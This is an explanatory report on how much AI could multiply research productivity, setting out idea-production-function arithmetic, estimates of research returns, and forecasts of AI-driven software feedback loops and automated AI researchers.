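# Scientific automation and abundance: what a tenfold or fiftyfold rise in research productivity would mean

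## What a research multiplier is and what is claimed for it

Scientific automation is the use of machines to do research, including reading papers, forming hypotheses, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. Instruments and computers have done parts of this for generations. In the 2020s, large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, began to do parts that had always required human thought. Companies now run these models as agents, programs that complete multi-step tasks with little supervision.

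A research multiplier is how many times faster research proceeds with AI than it would without it. For research on improving AI software, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, suggest asking how many weeks of work without AI would equal one week with it, so if the answer is five, the multiplier is five. Any such figure is an estimate, because nobody observes how fast the research would have gone without AI. Evidence that a field has sped up is not enough to establish a multiplier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to a new style of training, but this does not show how much of the research AI did.

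Several AI developers and some outside researchers expect multipliers of ten, fifty or more. They also expect abundance to follow, meaning that nearly everyone could afford the goods, health care and services that only the rich can afford today. Many economists expect slower gains, and other critics expect unequally shared gains or serious harm.

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the idea in 1965, when he imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if AI could automate all the human work that goes into scientific and technological advance. More minds have tended to mean more ideas,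 and the supply of minds would then depend on how fast people could build computers instead of on population.

### Four claims about four different things

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. In the October essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that AI could speed up discovery in biology at least tenfold, delivering 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. That period begins only once there is what Amodei calls powerful AI: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The forecast is far lower than those numbers might suggest because Amodei allows for things that more intelligence cannot speed up. Amodei is also open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both imply a speedup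 of at least a hundredfold, so the doubt seems to be about how soon such a pace could begin.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. Taken literally, that is a multiplier of 10 or 120. But the sentence begins with "if" and directly follows two sentences about using AI to do AI research, so it is hard to read as a forecast for medicine or physics. The same passage mentions scientists who say they are two or three times more productive than before AI, which is a claim about individuals' work.

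The broadest claim comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), they argued that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. By this they mean all the progress one would expect by 2125 if technology kept advancing at roughly the pace of the last hundred years. They illustrate the scale by replaying the twentieth century at ten times the speed, so that the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and people first walk on the moon in mid-1929. Their decade begins when AI systems contribute about as much research effort as all human researchers do, which they expect within twenty years. The forecast assumes that developers do not agree to slow down.

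The fiftyfold figure comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI model working at about 50 times human thinking speed in September 2027. As a result, the company's algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI, improve about fifty times faster. The figure does not cover the supply of chips or science outside AI.

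Any one of these could come true while the others fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a century of progress could arrive in a decade with no progress in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced far enough. Amodei's prediction would then fail even though theirs came true. Even careful writers confuse which kind of progress a prediction covers. A footnote in *AI 2027* credits Amodei with expecting a century of *technological* progress in a decade, but his prediction was about biology and medicine.

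### Six quantities and the steps between them

Most of the confusion goes away once the thing being multiplied has a name. Six quantities come up again and again.

| Quantity | Usual measure | What stands between it and the next |
|---|---|---|
| Papers produced | Articles and preprints a year | Whether the extra papers reflect useful thinking or only cheaper writing |
| Research effort | Thinking work by people and AI, in human-researcher equivalents | Duplicated work, harder problems, slow experiments |
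| Rate of discovery | Correct and important findings a year | Engineering, trials and manufacture |
| Rate of technological progress | How fast the things people can make and do improve | Adoption, and all the work in the economy that the technology leaves untouched |
| Economic growth | Yearly rise in income per person | Who receives the income, and whether it buys what people lack |
| Human welfare | Health, length of life, freedom from poverty, satisfaction with life | |

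Papers come first on the list because they are the easiest to count, although they are more a result of research effort than a cause of it. A small gain in one item can also come with a large gain in a later one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of an economics journal, expresses doubt that AI will do much for total growth soon, but acknowledges that better health could matter more to people than anything in the growth figures.

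A number that belongs in one row is easily mistaken for one that belongs in another, as a recent case shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A *Fortune* news story, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But running time doesn't measure output. It is only a rough measure even of effort, because eight hours of an agent's work may be worth a week of a person's or nothing. OpenAI had warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such metrics.

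Later figures partly support the warning. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November data, gives an elevenfold rise in agent time, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. It also reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on an index of capability since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. So measured progress was about a sixth faster, despite the much larger rise in agent time. This comparison may understate the agents' effect, because their running time overtook human working time only in June 2026, and much of what they worked on then may not have reached a finished model yet.

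Somebody who wants to judge a promise of abundance therefore has a series of questions to get through:

- How much does progress speed up when research effort rises, and can AI research keep accelerating itself?
- Which parts of science will more intelligence not hurry, and what has AI done for science up to now?
- How much of any faster science reaches economic growth, and why do the forecasts of growth lie so far apart?
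- What would the growth and the new technology do for health, poverty and satisfaction with life, and who would receive the gains?
- What dangers come with the speed, and how fast should anyone want to go?

A confident answer to the first does nothing to settle the fourth.

### Productivity and the two per cent baseline

All these multipliers apply to a baseline, and for the economy that baseline is unusually steady. Productivity is output per unit of input, and its growth is what makes people richer over the long run. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity, the measure economists most often use to gauge technology, is the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of extra workers and machines.

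The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that US income per person has grown roughly 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and over the whole period it has risen about twentyfold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise the growth rate, though slowly. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived within those 150 years, and none of them raised it. Jones's slides for a talk on the essay include a more pessimistic reading of the same record, in which the great inventions kept growth from falling and AI may be the next one to hold it at 2 per cent.

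In the boldest version of the claim, a century's growth in income would arrive in a decade along with a century's technology. A century of 2 per cent growth multiplies income about sevenfold, so income would have to rise by about 22 per cent a year for that decade. None of the four claims above includes such a rise, so a reader who takes "ten times faster" to mean living standards is adding an assumption.

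There is a second complication, which is that the 2 per cent has become steadily more expensive to produce. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a simple product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the growth that each researcher yields. The evidence suggests that it has fallen. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Many models of growth nevertheless assume that research productivity stays constant, in which case ten times as many researchers would permanently give ten times the growth rate.

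Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper found much the same elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of the firms in their sample. For the United States as a whole, they measured research effort as spending on research and other intellectual products divided by the wages of highly educated workers. By that measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so growth in total factor productivity is a little over half its 1930s rate.

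The figures for the whole economy include new fields and still show research productivity falling, which answers the objection that new fields might make up for the decline in older ones. But the four economists count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Scientists could be making as many discoveries as ever, with each one adding a smaller percentage as the total grows.

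The finding matters for judging a multiplier because the United States has already had a tenfold rise in research effort. Effort has grown by an average of 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, a pace at which a tenfold rise takes a little over fifty years, and economic growth did not go up. A sudden rise would do more than a slow one, and the formula economists use to link research effort to progress can be used to calculate how much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the finding and account for it in their estimate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold to produce ten times the progress over a decade.

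### AI as a researcher in December 2026

AI research has the most detailed record of what agents can do, because developers can watch their own staff use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents finish 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates vary widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs and serves models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

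In September OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff largely credited humans with the main ideas behind its two latest models, but some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones.

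This progress is rapid by ordinary standards but slower than some forecasts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of task that agents complete inside OpenAI, at an 80 per cent success rate, with the projection in *AI 2027*, and finds that the real figure grew much more slowly between June and October. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires it to complete work lasting days or weeks autonomously, as a good employee would. Agents that fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they are given fall some way short of that, so by this part of the definition the 5-to-10-year period has not yet begun.

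## Calculating how far more research effort speeds up progress

Economists link research effort to progress through the idea production function. This formula gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Charles Jones introduced the usual version in 1995:

growth rate of technology = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity. R is research effort, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The constant c only sets the scale. The exponents lambda and beta describe two separate ways in which extra research yields less and less.

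The parallel-effort exponent, λ, measures how strongly the pace of research responds to more simultaneous effort. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is below 1, mainly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at three quarters in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so a hundred times the effort makes research only about thirty times faster.

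The fishing-out exponent, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, as anglers catch the easy fish first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, which means that each doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to about a fifth. But β varies widely by field. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.4 for the US economy, 0.2 for computer chips, and between 2.5 and 7.2 on seven of their eight measures of crop yields.

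When research effort jumps, λ determines how much research speeds up at first, and β determines how soon the gain fades. When effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, effort that grows 4 per cent a year produces technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year. Steady growth in effort therefore leads to a constant pace of progress rather than a rising one, which fits the American record since the 1930s.

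### A worked example

Suppose human research effort keeps growing at 4 per cent a year and, from some date on, AI makes total effort k times what it would have been. How long would it then take to make the progress that normally takes a century?

The formula looks awkward because technology appears on both sides. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure these exponents, gives the standard solution, which is to track A^β instead of A. The yearly gain in A^β depends only on effort, so the gains from successive years can be added together.

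Write n for the growth rate of human effort (0.04 here) and count the starting level of A^β as 1. On the normal path A^β grows at the rate λn, so a century adds e^(100λn) − 1, where e is about 2.718. With AI, each year adds k^λ times as much as it otherwise would, so T years add k^λ · (e^(λnT) − 1). Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + (e^(100λn) − 1) / k^λ) / (λn)

where ln is the natural logarithm. β has dropped out, because the normal century already includes the effect of fishing out. As a check, k = 1 gives T = 100, as it should.

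For a tenfold jump with λ = 1, e^4 is 54.6. Subtracting 1 leaves 53.6, dividing by 10 gives 5.36, and adding 1 gives 6.36. The logarithm of that is 1.85, and dividing by 0.04 gives 46 years. Other cases work the same way:

| λ | Effort × 10 | Effort × 50 | Effort × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 years | 18 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.75 | 49 years | 23 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 55 years | 32 years | 9 years |

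Over the century as a whole, a tenfold rise in research effort roughly doubles the pace of progress, and a fiftyfold rise makes it three to five times faster. With λ = 1, a tenfold jump makes progress ten times faster on the first day. The speedup falls to 3.8 after five years and 2.5 after ten, because technology has advanced and the remaining ideas are harder to find. The first decade brings 44 years' worth of normal progress, and the remaining 56 years' worth of the century's total takes another 36 years.

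A one-off jump in research effort is in effect a head start. Human effort growing at 4 per cent a year would reach ten times its present level in 58 years anyway, so a tenfold jump can never put the world more than 58 years ahead of where it would have been, whatever the value of λ. The head start is smaller in fields where effort was already growing fast. It is about 34 years in chip research, where Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that effort grew by nearly 7 per cent a year.

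These calculations assume that research effort keeps growing after the jump. If it rose tenfold and then stayed flat, the century's progress would take 134 years with λ = 1, which is longer than it would take with no AI and steadily growing human effort. A claim that AI will multiply research effort by ten, fifty or a thousand is therefore incomplete without an assumption about how effort changes afterwards.

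### The effort that a century in a decade requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse do say what happens afterwards, and most of their case depends on it. They calculate how much research effort it would take to keep technology advancing at ten times its normal pace for ten years. Effort must first jump by 10^(1/λ), or about 21.5 times, to reach that pace. It must then grow ten times as fast as usual, at 40 per cent a year, to keep the pace from falling back. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29 times, for a total increase of about 620-fold, which is why they say research effort must rise 600-fold or more.

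The figure is somewhat low. To go through a century's progress at a constant tenfold pace, effort has to grow after the jump by as much as it would have grown in a century, which is about 55-fold rather than 29-fold, and this brings the total nearer to 1,200-fold. Timing also makes a large difference, because effort added early contributes for longer. A single jump of about 210-fold at the start of the decade would be enough if effort then grew at its usual 4 per cent a year. If effort instead climbs at a steady rate from its starting level, most of it arrives near the end, and the rise has to be about 2,700-fold. These corrections weaken the argument only slightly, since MacAskill and Moorhouse go on to allow for a 10,000-fold requirement to cover the limits set by experiments and equipment.

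MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the supply to be far larger than that. By their estimate, the number of AI copies that developers can run at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 coming from models becoming cheaper to run and a factor of 2.5 from the growing stock of computing hardware. Human research effort grows at about 4 per cent a year. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of 2,400 per cent to 4 per cent. The formula depends on the number of doublings, and by that measure AI effort grows about 80 times faster.

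They do not assume that this trend continues unchanged. They give two scenarios for the ten years after AI research effort draws level with that of all human researchers:

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models | None | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running models | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
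| Rise in AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, electricity and other limits have already stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and so speeds up its own improvement. The aggressive scenario includes the loop. (One passage gives the lower end of the range as ten billion-fold, which does not match the ten million in the scenario itself.)

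MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten-million-fold rise would raise total factor productivity about 50-fold, equal to more than three hundred years of normal progress. The result is easy to check. If effort rises F-fold at a steady rate over ten years, and m is that yearly rate (the logarithm of F divided by ten), then

years of normal progress = ln(1 + (n/m) · (F^λ − 1)) / (λn)

For F = 10 million and λ = 0.75, this comes to about 280 years. The small difference probably arises because they calculated in yearly steps. Their arithmetic is sound, and the margin is wide. A century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, and the conservative scenario has it growing fivefold.

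When AI's research effort equals that of human researchers, total effort has only doubled, which by the formula for a one-off jump shortens a century of progress to about 83 years. Nearly all the acceleration comes from the growth after that point, so its size depends heavily on what is growing and for how long.

### Treating an AI copy as a researcher

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort in two ways. Until AI reaches parity with human researchers, they measure its effort by what it contributes. They define parity as the point where AI adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. After that, they assume its effort grows in proportion to the number of copies running. They call this reasonable but acknowledge that others may disagree.

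A thousand copies of one model may contribute less than a thousand extra scientists. The copies have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they may be more likely than a thousand people to try the same idea. In the formula, this would mean a lower λ for AI than for humans. At OpenAI in 2026, agents' running time rose far more than measured progress did. But those agents were much less capable than human researchers, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what happens once agents match them.

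The assumption could also be too cautious. Developers can use better algorithms and more computing power to make models smarter instead of running more of them, and in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a chess game as evidence of how much a gain in ability can be worth. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat a "world" team for which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed and voted.

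But the same game is also a reason to doubt a calculation based on headcount. If tens of thousands more players could not make up for one better player, many copies of a merely good researcher may not achieve much either. The case for very fast progress looks stronger if AI systems keep getting better at research than if they only become more numerous, and the 25-fold figure counts only the increase in numbers.

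### Extrapolating the 25-fold trend

The 25-fold figure describes recent years fairly well. For its hardware part, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume growth of 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption, though down from roughly sixfold in 2023, an exceptional year.

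The estimate for running costs is based on the price of a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall, or roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so tenfold is near the bottom of the range. Part of any such fall comes from cheaper chips, so the hardware figure may partly double-count it. A more serious problem is that a small, cheap model can match an older one on a test without matching it at research, and we can't tell from price trends how much of the gain would carry over.

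It is harder to judge whether the trend can last. If hardware grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, there would be about 9,500 times as much of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the largest training runs to reach limits on power and other inputs after growing about another 10,000-fold, probably well within a decade. The web version of their paper adds that larger training runs may already be bringing smaller improvements. The conservative scenario is therefore the better test of the argument.

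That scenario still requires algorithms to become 2.5 times more efficient every year for a decade after training runs have stopped growing. If hardware doubled every year, as assumed, but efficiency did not improve, ten years would produce about 80 years of progress with λ at 0.75, just short of a century. Gains in algorithms would have to make up the difference. Past gains may themselves have depended on growing hardware, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Erdil and colleagues mention this as one of the influences that a simple count of researchers can leave out. If past gains did depend on hardware, efficiency gains would slow at the same time as the growth of training runs, and the two parts of the scenario would not be independent.

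### How little history reveals about λ

λ is the least well-supported number in the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their value of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it rather than measured it. The choice of λ also affects the estimate of β. If researchers partly get in one another's way, fishing out explains less of the fall in research productivity, so Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β drops from 3.1 with λ = 1 to 2.4 with λ = 0.75.

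Erdil and colleagues show why the historical record cannot settle whether progress fails to keep up with growing research effort because researchers crowd one another (a low λ) or because easy ideas run out (a high β). In Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014, the two series rose together so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that the two causes cannot be distinguished. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. The best estimates were 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51).

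The estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise, at about 0.25, provided that λ is above zero. That ratio is enough to predict how fast technology grows when research effort grows steadily, as it did in the past. But the response to a sudden surge in effort, which is what AI forecasts describe, depends on λ alone. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that measured research effort has no effect on productivity. The measure of effort may simply be poor, so they do not conclude that research is useless, but the belief that more research drives growth has to rest on other evidence.

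Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2, which is not encouraging for the forecasts. The studies vary widely in method, and the results show some sign of publication bias, journals' tendency to print certain results more readily than others. Estimates were higher when a study measured research by the number of workers, which is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's method. So 0.2 is probably too low for this purpose, but it is a published average, and the next table shows how much the results depend on λ.

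| λ | One-off jump in effort needed for a century in ten years | Years of progress in ten years if effort rises 10 million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110-fold | 310 |
| 0.75 | 210-fold | 280 |
| 0.5 | 830-fold | 220 |
| 0.2 | 690,000-fold | 59 |

Any λ between 0.5 and 1 puts a century of progress in a decade comfortably within reach, though the size of the forecast varies. At 0.2, even ten million times the research effort gives just under six decades of progress in one, which falls short of a century but would still be an extraordinary acceleration.

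MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, conclude that λ for AI should be closer to 1, because copies of an AI model need not become less able as their number grows. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, because the profession's expansion drew in less able people. Part of the fall in research productivity would then have nothing to do with crowding or with harder ideas. Ekerdt and Wu instead apply the correction to the difficulty of finding ideas, and find that it nearly doubles the long-run growth that standard models predict.

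The effect on the worked example is moderate. A 49 per cent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year, so effort adjusted for ability would have grown by roughly 2.8 per cent a year instead of 4. With λ = 1, a tenfold jump in effort would then produce a century's progress in about 33 years instead of 46.

Even if everyone agreed on the past value of the exponent λ, it might not hold for much larger increases in research effort. American research effort has doubled about four and a half times since the 1930s. In the conservative scenario, it doubles 23 times in ten years. As effort grows, researchers may run out of work that can be done in parallel, leaving extra help with little to do but wait for experiments that must be done in sequence.

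MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this possibility in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. They replace the power of R with its logarithm, so that each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. They set the new formula to respond to small changes from today's level of effort as the old one does with λ = 0.75, and they ignore fishing out. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts productivity growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, about thirteen times the normal rate. Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, growth averages about 10.6 per cent a year, which gives about seventy years of normal progress in ten. Fishing out would reduce this further, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this formula.

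## Estimating whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario depends on a software feedback loop, in which AI keeps improving the algorithms, training data and code behind AI models without needing more chips. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, but a company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost at once. If any part of AI progress can speed itself up within a few years, it is probably the software. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

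Some forecasters simulate an AI company and estimate how much each new generation of AI would speed up the company's research. Others, mostly economists, try to estimate a single number that determines whether the acceleration would continue or fade.

### The fiftyfold multiplier in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* defines the AI research progress multiplier as the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so it is much harder to raise than coding speed.

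The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the scenario. When the fictional company reaches a multiplier of 50, half of its progress runs fifty times faster and the half from computing power continues at the usual rate, so overall progress is about 25 times faster.

The scenario's forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one level of AI ability to the next. They then shortened that time by how much they thought the AI available at each stage would speed up the research. These speedups were their own judgements, since no such AI existed to measure.

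### From one multiplier to three stages

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which follows a leading company through three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires the judgement to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results, which the forecasters call "research taste". This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary. The third stage is takeoff, in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human experts or progress stalls for lack of computing power.

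The model separates coding from judgement because they run into different limits. Faster coding gets experiments ready sooner, but the experiments still have to wait for computers to run on. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so the forecasters expect it to drive most of any takeoff. With Lifland's median settings, however, each doubling of the multiplier through better judgement alone took 20 per cent longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations.

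The new model initially pushed the forecasts for full automation of coding back by three to five years. The largest single reason, accounting for about two years, was a lower estimate of how much early AI systems would speed up research. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. It also contained a programming error that overstated how much AI systems would help in the period between today's systems and the automated coder.

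The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters relied mainly on the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It had kept doubling about every four months as new models came out.

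It is hard to know what time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one in that same update because a new model had impressed him. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on this measure. Changing one setting, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

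*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) instead gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version of the method starts from current uplift, which Kokotajlo puts at 2, so AI adds 1 to the normal speed of 1. If the added part doubles every five months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

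The starting value is the weak point in these estimates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

METR then found that Anthropic as a whole was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup, which implies a multiplier of about 1.7. On that measure, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the same group had judged it to be moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will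 probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

Such a large shift after one report shows that the earlier dates rested on little evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting, but argues that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, based on the companies' own statements.

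### The test of r

Economists ask whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. This depends on the return to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort therefore more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress accelerates, whereas it slows if r is below 1.

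The test follows from the idea production function. If research effort R is proportional to software efficiency A, the formula becomes

growth rate of software = c · A^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the return r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ = 1, then β = 1/r. When r is 1.5, β is two thirds and the exponent λ − β is one third. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the pace of progress by 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent, and ten doublings make it ten times faster. When r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and the exponent is minus one quarter, so each doubling slows the pace by about 16 per cent, and ten doublings reduce it to less than a fifth of its original speed.

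Turning doublings into dates requires an estimate of how long the first one takes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model. Ten doublings would then take almost four years at a constant pace, about 20 months if r is 1.5, and about nine years if r is 0.8.

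Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and no one knows whether that much improvement is possible. The return must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve beyond physical limits.

Even if the return were below 1, research could speed up sharply when AI took over, though the gain would fade afterwards. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes roughly 500,000. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers (between 2 million and 200 million, allowing for uncertainty), whereas leading companies employ thousands.

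### What the estimates of r can support

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three fields of AI research in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds an estimate for the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support.

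| Kind of software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so the data fit both an accelerating loop and a fading one. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's values across three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of efficiency would raise the pace of progress by 31 per cent, and the pace would reach ten times today's in about 17 months.

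The date depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, whereas crowding should make the pace less than double. With the same r and MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 30 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but it requires software to become about 60,000 times more efficient instead of several hundred times.

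The historical estimates of r may also be too high for a loop without new hardware. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period they cover, and some inventions work much better with more of it. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore have depended on more chips. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

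### When cheaper AI is not better AI

The usual test of r treats a gain in efficiency as a gain in the number of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. The test may still give a useful lower limit, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

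Tadepalli doesn't think that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of necessary tasks, and tracks the share of tasks that AI can do and how much work a given amount of computing power can do on those tasks.

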